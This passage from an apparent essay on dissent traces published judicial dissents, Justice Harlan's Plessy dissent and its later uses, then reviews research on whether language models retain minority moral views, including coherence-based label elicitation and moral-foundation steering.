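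The second reason, protecting judges from pressure, is especially strong in an international court, where a judge may depend on his home state for his next post. Studies of the International Court of Justice, which publishes its votes, found that judges supported their own state in about 76 to 86 percent of cases. The European Court of Human Rights also publishes dissents. In its important judgments from 1960 to 2006 that found a violation, Raffaelli reports, national judges dissented in favour of their home state in 16 percent of cases, while other judges dissented in favour of a state in 8 percent. Pressure could explain these figures, but so could sympathy or a judge's better knowledge of his own country's law. Secrecy would protect judges from pressure, but it would also stop anyone from finding out how often they favour their own states.

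Defenders of the Court of Justice add that it already publishes an alternative view. An Advocate General, a member of the court who does not vote, gives a reasoned public opinion on many cases before the judges decide. When the judges reject that advice, the losing argument is still on record, although it is not a judge's dissent.

### The reply, and Germany's choice

The main reply is that a unanimous judgment hides disagreement without removing it. Šimáčková, then a judge of the Czech Constitutional Court, defends dissent in *Dissenting Opinions in Constitutional Courts* (2021), partly because informed and reasonable people often still disagree after thorough argument. She quotes the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who thinks a dissent forces the majority to give better reasons and can make its decision more legitimate, because readers can see that the judges considered the alternative and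 rejected it. Weiler's view directly contradicts Hand's, but it is close to Rabbi Judah's in that the losing opinion supports the winning one.

Discussing government pressure on judges, Šimáčková asks whether secrecy might weaken each judge's sense of responsibility for the result. She concedes that in some EU states disloyalty to the government could now end a judge's career, but thinks a long term without reappointment would probably be the best protection. She also describes how the president of Romania's constitutional court refused to publish dissents in which a judge accused the majority of interfering with the rule of law. A 2017 court decision then barred separate opinions from directly criticizing the court's rulings. Here secrecy protected the majority from a fellow judge's criticism. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommends that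 courts publish separate opinions with the judgment in every case.

Šimáčková also criticizes dissenters. In a 2021 Czech case about shop closures during the pandemic, a judge used his dissent to describe what his colleagues had said in private, which she thought broke the confidentiality of their deliberations. Her objection does not apply to publishing dissents in general, since a court can keep its discussions secret and still publish the resulting opinions, as the US Supreme Court does.

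Germany answered these questions differently for different courts. The commission that worked on its nineteenth-century law of court organization had argued that law develops better through reflection in libraries than through quarrels over polemical dissents. In 1970, however, parliament allowed judges of the Federal Constitutional Court to publish their dissents, and in the same reform gave them a single twelve-year term, the kind of protection Šimáčková recommends. According to *Judicial Dissent* (2010), European legislatures generally gave this right only to constitutional judges because those judges review the acts of elected politicians and so have a political function. Hand had worried about disunity in such cases, but the legislatures treated their political character as a reason to allow published dissents.

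### Whether law changes as readily without published dissents

If a recorded dissent only marks what was rejected, courts that keep dissents secret should reverse themselves about as often as courts that publish them. No study seems to test this properly. A researcher could count how often the German court departed from its own decisions before and after 1970, or compare it with the Italian court, which still publishes no dissents. But many other things changed in Germany after 1970, and the rule alone may matter little. Raffaelli notes that courts with similar rules on separate opinions have developed very different habits. Researchers also can't see which opinions lost in a secret vote, so they could count reversals but not how often a court later adopted a judge's losing argument.

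A court can reverse itself quickly without a published dissent. In 1961 the Italian Constitutional Court upheld a criminal law that punished a wife for adultery but a husband only if he kept a concubine. In 1968 it struck the law down, on the ground that the unequal treatment no longer fitted social reality. The reversal took seven years, compared with 58 from *Plessy* to *Brown*, but this is weak evidence that courts change faster without dissents, because Italian opinion on the family was changing fast in the 1960s. The case does show that later judges can change their minds without a colleague's dissent.

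Many losing arguments are also published when courts vote in secret. Lawyers criticize judgments in journals, the losing party's arguments are often public, and Advocates General at the Court of Justice publish opinions that the Court sometimes rejects. If courts with secret votes turned out to change the law as readily as courts that publish dissents, these other records might be the reason. The finding would then weaken the claim that judges need to write dissents, but not the case for keeping the arguments.

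## The case that later change makes a dissent matter: Harlan in Plessy v. Ferguson

On another view, a dissent becomes great only after the law has moved towards it for other reasons. Reformers win by their own efforts, then look back for dissenting judges to claim as predecessors. On this view, Harlan is famous because segregation fell, and it would have fallen without his dissent.

The more familiar account gives the dissent more credit. Urofsky (2007), in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the Supreme Court, writes that Harlan's opinion finally "carried the day". That could mean that Harlan's words helped to change the law, or only that the law later changed to match his position, and the two claims need different evidence. According to Literary Hub's *Just How Partisan Is the Supreme Court*, people can rarely tell at the time which dissents will succeed, because a dissent's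 fate "lies in the hands of history".

### Canon, anti-canon and archive

Legal scholars use the word "canon" for the texts that most shape constitutional law. Primus (1998), in *Canon, Anti-Canon, and Judicial Dissent*, begins with a survey of eleven major casebooks, the collections of cases that American law students learn from. Ten Supreme Court cases appeared in all eleven, and all but one of them had established propositions that still shaped the law. The exception shows that a case can be essential reading even if its rule no longer shapes the law. Such cases make up the anti-canon, which lawyers study as examples of what courts must not do. Primus pairs these cases with their dissents, such as Harlan's in *Plessy*. When everyone treats a majority opinion as a terrible mistake, the dissent printed after it becomes the obvious model of what the Court should have said.

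In *The Anticanon* (2011), the legal scholar Jamal Greene discusses *Dred Scott*, *Plessy*, *Lochner* and *Korematsu*. In *Lochner* (1905) the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, and in *Korematsu* (1944) it upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Greene writes that "we are what we are not", meaning that cases like these help define the constitutional order by marking its limits.

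Aleida Assmann, a German scholar of cultural memory, uses "canon" more broadly, for whatever a culture keeps teaching, performing and rereading. She contrasts it with the archive, which holds what the culture stores but does not use. In a museum, the paintings on the walls are the canon, and the many more in the storeroom are the archive. In her terms, Harlan's dissent went into the archive in 1896, when the Court published it in its official reports. The dispute is about who later took it out, when, and for what purpose.

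### How Krishnakumar measured a dissent's fame

Krishnakumar (2000), in *On the Evolution of the Canonical Dissent*, tried to date this step. She called a dissent canonical if later Supreme Court opinions had cited it favourably at least ten times. She chose ten because citation counts drop sharply around that number, and most other dissents get no more than three or four. By August 1999, Harlan's dissent had 16 citations or quotations in ten cases, just enough to qualify. Holmes's dissent in *Lochner* had been cited in 25 cases.

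Krishnakumar argues that no dissent became canonical before the late 1930s because the Court hated to admit mistakes. Even when it adopted a dissenter's position, it gave some other ground and did not mention the dissenter. That changed after 1937, when the Court gave up the economic doctrine behind *Lochner*, which the public had already rejected. Justices first cited Holmes's dissent in *Lochner* in the late 1940s, about ten years after the doctrine had collapsed. Krishnakumar infers from the delay that they were honouring a view that had already prevailed. Later opinions usually quote Holmes to warn judges against repeating the mistake made in *Lochner*.

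Krishnakumar found a different pattern for Holmes and Louis Brandeis on free speech. Starting in the 1940s, while the Court was still upholding restrictions on speech, Justices cited their opinions and used them to build the new law. The Court abandoned the old doctrine only in 1969. In Krishnakumar's theory, a dissent can be either a memorial or a source of new law, and she puts Harlan's among the memorials.

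A dissent can remain obscure even after the law comes to agree with it. Justice Harlan Stone dissented in 1940 when the Court allowed a school board to make children salute the flag, and the Court reversed itself in 1943, but Krishnakumar found only three later cases that cited him. Lawyers quote the 1943 majority opinion instead. Dissenting from an infamous decision is not enough either. Hardly any Justice has cited the dissents in *Dred Scott*, and she attributes this to the Civil War and the Fourteenth Amendment, which repudiated the decision on a scale the dissenters could not have imagined. She similarly objects that William Brennan's idea that lasting dissents anticipate changes in moral standards describes the famous ones well, but does not explain why so many vindicated dissents remain obscure.

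Her test counts only what Supreme Court Justices wrote, so it misses anyone else who used a dissent, including the lawyers who argued before the Court.

### The case and the argument

*Plessy* was a test case. Homer Plessy, a Louisianan of one-eighth Black ancestry, sat in a whites-only train car so that the police would arrest him and he could challenge the law. *Harlan's Great Dissent* (Thompson, 1996) notes that one of the nine Justices took no part, so the vote was seven to one, though Krishnakumar and some others give it as eight to one.

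Harlan was an unlikely defender of Black citizens. He came from a slaveholding family in Kentucky, fought for the Union while opposing emancipation, and freed his own household slaves only when the Thirteenth Amendment forced him to. He became a Republican in 1868, partly because he had no place in Kentucky's other parties, and later called slavery the most perfect despotism that had ever existed. When critics pointed out that his views had changed, he said he would rather be right than consistent.

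In *Plessy*, Harlan reasoned that a railway is a kind of public highway, because the public authorizes it and has a right to use it, so Louisiana was regulating the use of a highway by race. He thought the Constitution does not permit any public authority "to know the race" of a person claiming civil rights. In the excerpt on the website Sage American History, he called the separation "a badge of servitude" and said that the offer of "equal" cars would mislead nobody. He predicted that the decision would prove as harmful as *Dred Scott* and would plant "the seeds of race hate" under the protection of the law.

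Harlan argued in his dissent that government may not classify citizens by race and that it may not create a caste, by which he meant a class of citizens whom the law treats as inferior. These two arguments usually lead to the same result. He wrote "There is no caste here" immediately before the sentence in which he called the Constitution color-blind. Segregation broke both rules, so he did not need to say which mattered more.

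Harlan opened the same paragraph by agreeing that the white race was dominant in prestige, education, wealth and power. He expected it to remain so "for all time" if it stayed true to its heritage and to constitutional liberty.

Another passage disparages the Chinese. Harlan described them as a race so different from his own that the United States did not let them become citizens and, with few exceptions, kept them out of the country. Yet in Louisiana, he wrote, a Chinese man could ride with white passengers, while a Black citizen who had perhaps risked his life for the Union would go to prison for doing so. The comparison shows that the law was inconsistent, but it is a convincing complaint only to readers who agree that the Chinese deserve less. Harlan's color-blind rule protected citizens, but he was willing to let race decide who could become one. Two years after *Plessy*, he joined the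 dissent in *United States v. Wong Kim Ark*, which would have denied citizenship to a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents.

### Who read it before 1954

Most white lawyers took little notice. Thompson thinks this was because the kind of segregation Harlan attacked was already well established. Holmes, who served with Harlan, wrote in 1919 that he "did not shine either in analysis or generalization". Abrham writes in the encyclopedia entry *Harlan, John Marshall (1833–1911)* that jurists and historians held him in low esteem from his death until the middle of the twentieth century. Hutchison (2015) writes in *The Harlan Renaissance* that for fifty years the dissent had "essentially zero influence" on racial thought or policy and survived in the footnotes of casebooks.

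Black Americans did read the dissent. Peter Canellos, a biographer of Harlan, told NPR (2021) that Black newspapers published it and that people read it aloud in Black churches, though it was "largely invisible in the white community". When Harlan died in October 1911, Black congregations around the country held memorial services for him without expecting any white person to come. Someone read the *Plessy* dissent aloud at one of these services, in the Metropolitan A.M.E. Church in Washington, according to an article by Canellos quoted in *On the 125th Anniversary of Plessy v. Ferguson, NY Times Publishes Op-Ed*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Canellos admires Harlan and may overstate such stories, but a week after Harlan died, the *Washington Bee*, a Black newspaper quoted in Collins's *Greater than Holmes?*, wrote that there was no man in the country "to whom the colored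 race is more indebted".

This evidence counts against Literary Hub's statement that nothing shows the dissent made any great impression on its early readers, though that is roughly true of white lawyers. It also complicates Assmann's distinction between canon and archive, because one community was reading the dissent in church while it lay in another's archive. When Harlan's dissent entered the canon therefore depends on whose canon is meant.

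### What Marshall's lawyers did with it

Thurgood Marshall led the NAACP's legal campaign against segregation and later became the first Black Justice. Constance Baker Motley, who worked for him and later became a federal judge, gave the best-known account of how he used the dissent. She recalled that when the lawyers met to discuss new legal theories, Marshall would read aloud from it. She believed that every brief they filed before *Brown* quoted it. She called the dissent his "bible", and thought that he admired Harlan's courage more than any other Justice's, including that of Earl Warren, who wrote *Brown*.

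She gave this account in a tribute after Marshall died in 1993, about forty years after the events, so it deserves some caution. But she was well placed to know what the briefs kept quoting. *The Legal Mind of Constance Baker Motley*, published by the African American Intellectual History Society, reports that she did legal research for the *Brown* briefs and proofread them, work she remembered as a "nightmare". The brief that Marshall's team filed for the second argument of *Brown* also supports her account, because it contains the sentence "That the Constitution is color blind is our dedicated belief."

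Her recollection describes several uses of the dissent. Reading Harlan aloud kept up the lawyers' spirits, and Thompson says that Marshall did it in his low moments. Canellos writes that Harlan's actions convinced Marshall and Motley that if one white Justice, a former slave owner, had seen what segregation was for, others might be persuaded too. The lawyers could also quote Harlan in a brief to put a Justice's name to an argument that the Court had rejected.

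Harlan's dissent became more important to the NAACP as its campaign against segregation changed. In *Remarks at the Thurgood Marshall Commemorative Luncheon* (1996), Motley explains that before the Second World War the NAACP attacked segregation where it was weakest, in graduate and professional schools. Southern states often had no separate schools of this kind for Black students, so the lawyers could win by showing that the state had provided nothing equal, without challenging *Plessy*. In 1946 they decided to attack segregation itself, beginning with public education, and *Plessy* became their biggest obstacle. They now needed to argue that separate facilities were unlawful even when they were equal, and Harlan was the only Justice who had made that argument in *Plessy*.

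Log College Press' *Justice Harlan and a Place for Dissent* reports that Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson, before she joined the Supreme Court, called the dissent "the blueprint" for Marshall's arguments. Her description goes further than Motley's recollections. A blueprint sets out the whole design, but much of what the NAACP argued in *Brown* came from elsewhere.

### What the Court said in *Brown*

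The Supreme Court's opinion in *Brown et al. v. Board of Education of Topeka et al.* (1954) never mentions Harlan. Thompson's statement that Marshall cited the dissent in *Brown* is about Marshall's work as a lawyer in the case.

The Court also reasoned differently from Harlan. It found the history of the Fourteenth Amendment inconclusive and said it could not "turn the clock back" to 1868 or even to 1896. It asked what public education had come to mean in American life, and whether separating children by race harmed them even when the buildings, teachers' salaries and other tangible things were equal. Two recent decisions about graduate students had already treated intangible things, such as the chance to exchange views with other students, as part of an equal education. To show that segregation harmed younger children, the Court relied on a finding by the Kansas court and on modern psychological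 research. In the memorial proceedings of the Supreme Court (1993), the Solicitor General recalled that Marshall had proved this harm with the help of the psychologist Kenneth Clark.

Under Harlan's reasoning, the Court would not have needed to consider whether segregation damages children or how important schools have become, because no public authority may know a citizen's race. Robert Carter, who argued the Kansas case for the NAACP, made a very similar argument to the Court, that no state may use race as a factor in providing education. The Court instead held that "separate but equal" had no place "in the field of public education", and left railways and everything else for later. It barred segregation on public beaches and golf courses in 1955, on buses in 1956 and in parks in 1958.

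*Brown* came closest to Harlan on what segregation means. The *Plessy* majority had denied that separation in itself implied inferiority, and Harlan had answered that everyone would admit it did. The *Brown* Court quoted the Kansas finding that people usually take segregation to denote "the inferiority of the negro group". The Court thus agreed with Harlan, but it relied on psychology and did not mention him.

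Krishnakumar treats this silence as evidence that the dissent was not a source for the decision. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Warren had a reason to leave Harlan out even if the dissent had impressed him. He wanted a unanimous opinion, and he told his colleagues that it should be short and above all should not accuse anyone. Harlan had accused the *Plessy* majority of accepting a sham, so quoting him would have made *Brown* read as a rebuke to the Court and to the South. The silence cannot show that the Justices were unmoved, but nothing in the opinion shows that the dissent changed a vote.

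### How the dissent became famous

The press credited Harlan before the Court did. Within days of *Brown*, the *New York Times* published an editorial headed "Justice Harlan Concurring", which Westin quotes in *John Marshall Harlan and the Constitutional Rights of Negroes*. The editorial said that the words of his "lonely dissent" had become, in effect, part of the law of the land. *Brown* did not adopt Harlan's rule, but the editorial is a clear example of the winning side claiming an earlier dissenter as a predecessor.

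The Court took longer to cite Harlan's dissent. According to Krishnakumar, a Justice first did so in 1961, in a case about sit-ins at segregated lunch counters, and the Court began quoting it frequently only in the late 1980s. In between, biographers and historians rebuilt Harlan's reputation and, more than fifty years after his death, began to list him among the great Justices.

The purpose of the quotations changed too. In the 1960s the Justices praised Harlan's wisdom about segregation, but from the 1980s they quoted him mainly as a warning, often in cases about affirmative action, which gives some preference to members of groups that have suffered discrimination. Justice Antonin Scalia, for example, cited the color-blind passage in 1989 when the Court struck down a Richmond programme that reserved city contracts for minority businesses. Marshall dissented. Thompson says that "Our constitution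 is colorblind" was Marshall's favourite line of Harlan's, and it had become an argument against programmes he defended. Motley was just as unhappy about the change, and in her 1996 speech she compared the end of affirmative action to the retreat from racial equality at the end of the nineteenth century, which *Plessy* had sealed.

### The 2023 decision and what Harlan meant

Both sides of this conflict cited Harlan in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Court ruled against the use of race in college admissions. Justice Jackson, dissenting, wrote that "Justice Harlan knew better" than colleagues who thought, soon after slavery, that the law had done enough for Black people. She was referring to his 1883 dissent from the decision that struck down a federal ban on discrimination in theatres, inns and railways. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority,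 quoted her words, agreed with them, and then quoted the color-blind passage from Harlan's dissent in *Plessy*. Both citations were accurate, because Harlan had defended a law that protected Black citizens and had also denied that the law may take account of color.

The columnist Jamelle Bouie then asked whether the majority might have understood Harlan better than its critics thought. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Debating the Legacy of Justice John Marshall Harlan* quotes Bouie's view that Harlan considered segregation unnecessary rather than wrong, because the Constitution could preserve racial hierarchy without state law.

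Bouie relied on Hutchison, who distinguishes three readings of "color-blind". Conservatives take it as a ban on any official use of race. Many writers on the left think that Harlan, who stood alone against segregation, would have wanted to remove every form of racial inequality. Others, including Hutchison, think he wanted to keep white people dominant. Hutchison's argument rests on the word "But". Harlan says that white people are dominant and will remain so, and then continues, "But in view of the Constitution, in the eye of the law", there is no dominant class. Hutchison reads this as a shift from describing society to describing law. On this reading, Harlan's denial that there is any caste must refer to legal caste, because he had just described a social one without objecting to it. Hutchison concludes that Harlan was as racist as the majority, and opposed segregation because it would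 stir up hatred at home and damage the country's reputation abroad.

The grammatical point is persuasive. Harlan promised only equality before the law, and his other opinions bear this out. In *Cumming v. Richmond County Board of Education* (1899), he wrote for a unanimous Court that refused to help Black parents in Georgia after their school board closed the Black high school and kept a white one open. This doesn't show that he opposed segregation to preserve white dominance. His prediction might equally have been meant to reassure white readers that they had nothing to fear from obeying the Constitution, as when he wrote that sixty million white people were "in no danger" from eight million Black people. Canellos replies to Bouie that Harlan's concern for Black people was straightforward and shows throughout his career, including in his dissent when the Court upheld a Kentucky law that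 forced Berea College to segregate. Loren Beth, another biographer, whom Thompson quotes, takes a middle position that fits the record best. Beth thinks equality was for Harlan "more a constitutional principle than a personal belief".

Neither Marshall's lawyers nor Roberts had to settle any of this. Both could use the sentence about the color-blind Constitution without the sentences about white dominance or the Chinese. A dissent is easier to use as an emblem when people leave out most of its text, and the color-blind sentence is short enough to quote on its own.

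### Working tool or emblem

The strongest evidence that Harlan's dissent was useful to later lawyers comes from before 1954. While *Plessy* was still the law, the NAACP's lawyers read the dissent, quoted it in their briefs and asked the Court to adopt something close to its rule. They cannot have chosen it only because his view had already prevailed. This is enough to refute the claim that a dissent matters only once others have changed the norm.

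Lawyers in 1953 could also have found the argument in the brief of Albion Tourgée, Plessy's lawyer. Tourgée had urged color-blind justice there, and Hutchison thinks Harlan probably took the phrase from him. Tourgée also went further than Harlan in one respect, asking whether the reputation of being white was not the most valuable sort of property in a country where white people held nineteen-twentieths of the wealth. His brief survived too, but a lawyer who quoted it would have been quoting the losing side's lawyer, while one who quoted Harlan was quoting a member of the Court. This is a reason to want judges to write dissents even when the losing arguments would survive elsewhere.

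It is hard to show that Harlan's dissent contributed much to the decision in Brown v. Board of Education. The norm of segregation was already weakening when Marshall's team began to challenge it directly. The NAACP's membership had doubled during the Second World War, as Black soldiers fought for democracy in segregated units, and two decisions on graduate schools had weakened the idea that separate education could be equal. The argument that the Court accepted in 1954 depended on these changes and on new psychological research. Without Harlan's dissent, Marshall would have lacked a source of encouragement and his best quotation, but he would probably still have won.

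The facts after 1954 fit the emblem reading much better. The *Times* editorial, the biographies and the Justices' citations all came after *Brown*, as did nearly all of Harlan's fame outside Black communities and the NAACP. Krishnakumar's word "memorial" accurately describes how the Court used the dissent in the 1960s.

But it is only part of her theory. She found that writers in progressive magazines praised Holmes in the 1920s and early 1930s in order to change constitutional law, and that the Justices began citing his *Lochner* dissent only after the law had changed. Harlan's dissent followed the same sequence over a longer period. Black churches and the NAACP used it first, and the Justices cited it later. A count of Supreme Court citations includes only the later stage.

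The dissent remained useful in legal argument after it became a symbol. By 2023 few American lawyers would have defended *Plessy*, so Harlan had far more authority than he did when Marshall quoted him. Roberts used that authority to argue against race-conscious admissions, a practice that did not exist in Harlan's time.

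## The case that language models keep minority moral views

Harlan's dissent stayed in print while courts ignored it, so anyone could look it up and read it in full. A language model keeps most of its corpus only as small adjustments to its weights, so a losing opinion isn't stored there as a separate text. People who think models keep minority views anyway argue that learning to predict text forces a model to learn what many different people would write, including people who are usually outvoted. They also argue that a model's default answers show only part of what it has learned, and that a good prompt or a few examples can bring out the rest. Experiments support this second claim well for common moral views and much less clearly for rare ones.

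### Why prediction rewards learning rare views

In the earlier example of a hundred texts, 95 give the majority's answer and five give a dissenter's. A model that always gives the dissent a probability of 5% incurs a penalty of −log 0.05, or about 3.0, on each dissent (using natural logarithms) and about 0.05 on each of the other texts. The five dissents then account for 15 of a total penalty of about 20. In most real texts, something earlier on the page identifies the author, such as a name, a citation or a turn of phrase. A model that has learned to use these clues, and has learned each side's arguments, can avoid most of the penalty. It gains more per text from learning the dissent than from learning the majority opinion.

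This training does not require the opinions to agree with each other. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper, questions whether language models should be required to be logically coherent, since their training text is generally incoherent. A model that can continue either opinion in *Plessy* is doing what its training rewards, whereas a lawyer who accepted both would be contradicting himself.

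There is some evidence that language models can pick up facts about writers that most readers miss. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. Human annotators chose correctly about 60% of the time, while a base model that had not been trained for the task did so about 80% of the time. This is only weak evidence about rare moral views, because gender is not a moral opinion and men and women both write a great deal.

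The argument has a limit, because a model gains more from learning a view that comes up often. If five texts in a hundred on a much-discussed subject take the dissenter's side, the corpus may contain thousands of examples. If only three texts in the whole corpus defend a view, a model gains almost nothing by learning it, and it needs its limited number of weights to learn everything else. The argument therefore works well for losing opinions that people kept writing about, but is weak for opinions that hardly anyone wrote down.

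### How the coherence method works

A base model asked a direct question often answers badly, even when it has learned what it needs. On three standard tests, Wen and colleagues found that base models given only an instruction often did no better than guessing. They introduced a method called Internal Coherence Maximization to get better answers without human help. It searches for the set of true-or-false labels that fit together best according to the base model itself, and it scores a whole set of labels at once:

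U = α · P − I

For each claim, the method shows the model all the other claims with their labels and records the probability the model gives to that claim's label. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is high when each label is easy to guess from the rest. I is the number of contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. It mainly serves to stop the search from giving every claim the same label, which would make the labels perfectly predictable. The number α sets the weight of P relative to I.

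Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step. It starts with about eight claims labelled at random. It then picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this causes. The new label stays if the score rises. It may also stay if the score falls, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on. The search can return to claims it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes.

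Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Labelling the second and fourth true and the others false gives a high score. The reverse labelling is just as free of contradictions and also follows a single rule. It scores lower only because the base model assigns a lower probability to that use of the word "harmless".

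Many moral outlooks are internally consistent, so coherence alone can't choose between them. The choice depends on the model's sense of what the words usually mean, which comes from the whole corpus. For minority views, this is the most important feature of the method. Wen and colleagues tested the method's limits by building pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model received no hint of this preference, and the method did no better than chance. They conclude that the method can bring out only concepts that are "salient" to the model.

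The method has a better chance of recovering a dissent in the corpus than the sun preference, because the model may have learned the dissent. But if the question does not mention the dissent, nothing in the method favors it over the usual view. Starting the search from a dissenter's labels might not help either. On a test of common misconceptions, the method's accuracy fell only moderately when every starting label was wrong. That helps if the aim is to find the accepted answer, but it suggests that the search might also move away from a dissent.

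### Moral judgments without human labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied the method to moral claims, using four open-weight base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and OLMo2-13B. For comparison, they prompted the base models and their chat versions directly with the same claims, with and without examples. They also fine-tuned models on human labels.

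The first test used the Commonsense Norm Bank, which collects about 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers on everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job with no notice. When asked directly about a sample of 2,024 items, the smallest Llama model did only slightly better than chance, and the largest was right about 75% of the time. With the coherence method, all four models reached at least 81%, which beat the chat models and matched or exceeded models fine-tuned on human labels.

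The second test, ETHICS, groups short scenarios by type of moral reasoning. The method helped most with everyday judgments, where Mistral rose from 67% to 96%, and least with utilitarian comparisons of which outcome is more pleasant, where Mistral rose from 49% to 60%. Fine-tuning on human labels still did better on this test, although base models fine-tuned on their own labels matched it on most tasks.

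The third test combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". An answer counted as an error if it failed to affirm a group's rights. Averaged over the four models, the base models were wrong on 11.97% of statements and the chat models on 9.85%. The coherence method was wrong on 4.1%.

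Finally, Alizadeh and colleagues used the method to replace human labels in post-training. They labelled 4,000 examples with it and used these to train a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. That model then labelled the rest of a set of about 199,000 examples. The final reward model agreed with the Norm Bank's judgments 71.3% to 75.4% of the time, close to the rate for a reward model trained on human labels.

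These results are good evidence of latent capacity. The base models' direct answers were poor, but the same weights produced much better answers without any human-supplied labels. Post-training cannot be the source of this moral knowledge, because the base models had received none. Some of the test items may have been in the training text. Wen and colleagues could not rule this out for their tests with Llama models, whose training corpus is not public. The human-rights result would be harder to explain this way, because its statements come from combining a list of rights with a list of groups.

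### Whose morality the method recovered

However, the answers counted as correct were the common ones. The Norm Bank records its crowdworkers' judgments, and a model scores well by agreeing with them. ETHICS went further and excluded disagreement before testing. It used annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, required a high level of agreement (four out of five, for example), and left out ambiguous items. A scenario that split annotators three to two would not normally have been included, so dissent on such scenarios could neither help nor hurt a model's score.

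The method looks for the most salient consistent reading of words like "wrong" and "polite", and the tests give credit for the reading that most annotators share, so both favour the prevailing reading. A score of 81% or more shows that base models have learned the prevailing morality of their English-speaking sources, but not whether they have also learned the morality of the people who disagreed.

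Many of the groups in the human-rights test are minorities, but the view it rewards, that every group has the same basic rights, is the official position of most governments. A model can affirm the rights of a small religious group without stating an unpopular opinion. Some of the answers counted as errors are also debatable. One of the statements would be that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country. A model that labels it false may be denying that they ought to have the right, or it may be describing what their government allows. All the models made far fewer errors when the statements used "should have" instead of "have", which suggests that some of the errors were descriptions of the rights people have in practice.

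The gains were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity, and Alizadeh and colleagues don't explain why. People write about these subjects from openly opposed moral positions. If the corpus contains several consistent outlooks on them, no single set of labels will be much easier to predict than its rivals, so the method will gain less from any of them. The weak results would then be a sign that the models had kept the disagreement. But they could equally mean that the models had learned little about these groups, and the error rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

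A more direct test, which the study did not attempt, would use the items discarded from ETHICS. Researchers could check whether the method recovers the majority's labels and, given some indication of who is judging, the outvoted annotators' labels too.

### Moral distinctions in base models

Another way to find out what a base model has learned is to examine its internal state. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* for seven base models and the post-trained version of each. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral concerns fall into at least five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

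As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. For each moral foundation, Yu and colleagues averaged the activations for about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The result was a direction representing that foundation. They checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, measuring whether posts labelled "loyalty", for example, lay further along the loyalty direction than other posts.

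The models separated posts labeled with a moral foundation from posts without that label in all 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations. The separation was generally clearest for authority and weakest for loyalty. Some of the differences were small. At the reported minimum, a post with the label would outrank a post without it slightly more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figures also come from whichever layer separated the posts best, which inflates them. Still, none of these models had been through post-training, so the distinctions must come from learning to predict text.

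Post-training then sharpened the distinction for care in the smaller Llama model and for sanctity in Mistral, but blurred all five distinctions in the smallest Qwen model. Yu and colleagues describe this as rewiring what was already there. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work consistent with this, in which post-training mostly changed stylistic words rather than the substance of answers.

The directions also affect a model's answers. When Yu and colleagues added a foundation's direction to the activations, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire moved towards that foundation, and subtracting it moved them away. This worked reliably in 68 of 70 cases. Strengthening loyalty, authority and sanctity also made the models' political self-descriptions more conservative, as psychologists would expect from studies of people. Post-training made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive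 to steering, but made the smaller Llama model and Mistral more responsive.

A moral foundation is a kind of concern, and people who share a concern can reach opposite verdicts. In the 2023 admissions case, both sides of the Supreme Court argued about fairness and disagreed about the outcome. A model could therefore distinguish fairness from loyalty perfectly and still have learned only one side's idea of what fairness requires. The Reddit labels show which concern a post expresses, but they don't test whether the model can identify who holds an opinion, how many people reject it or what reasons its defenders give. The shift in political self-description is closer to a view, but conservatism is a common one. The study does support a weaker claim that a defender of latent capacity still needs, which is that base models contain the material from which different moral views could be built.

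### Naming the group

The coherence method recovers the prevailing view when a claim does not mention whose view is wanted. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, therefore put a group's name into each claim. A typical claim is that most people from Brazil would give a certain answer to a survey question. The base model uses the coherence method to label a set of such claims. The labelled claims then serve as examples in a prompt for the chat version of the model, which predicts the group's answers to other questions.

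Mahbub and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B predict how people in 13 countries answered international survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA. It got 63.9% right without examples, 71.7% with examples it had labeled itself, and 71.2% with examples showing the true survey answers. On American surveys, it again did about as well with its own labels as with the true answers (81.9% and 81.0%), but the gain was significant only for Democrats and Republicans, not Independents. The method also improved essays on political questions. A second model rated how well each essay represented a group, with five as the top score. The score for Republicans rose from 2.80 to 3.88, while the score for Democrats started at 4.75 and barely changed.

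One comparison by Mahbub and colleagues is especially useful to the case for latent capacity. When they altered the method's labels so that just as many were correct but they no longer fitted together, accuracy dropped by about eight points on both surveys. The model evidently gains something from a coherent set of opinions beyond the individual answers, which suggests that it learned from the corpus which opinions tend to go together. Rabbi Judah wanted people to keep this kind of knowledge, since he wanted each rejected opinion recorded with the name of the person who held it.

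But a method that prefers predictable opinions may get the exceptions wrong, such as Beit Shammai's lenient rulings.

The method did worst for the countries the corpus probably contained least about. Nigeria and Russia showed no significant gain, and Brazil's results got worse. For each of the three countries with the lowest scores, Mahbub and colleagues added four human labels on the questions about which the model was least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria reached 70%, compared with 42% when the four labels were for randomly chosen questions. Four answers are unlikely to teach a model Nigerian public opinion, so the model must already have learned a good deal about it, and the labels helped it select between possible patterns. This is some of the best evidence that a few examples can bring out a view that the model does not produce without them.

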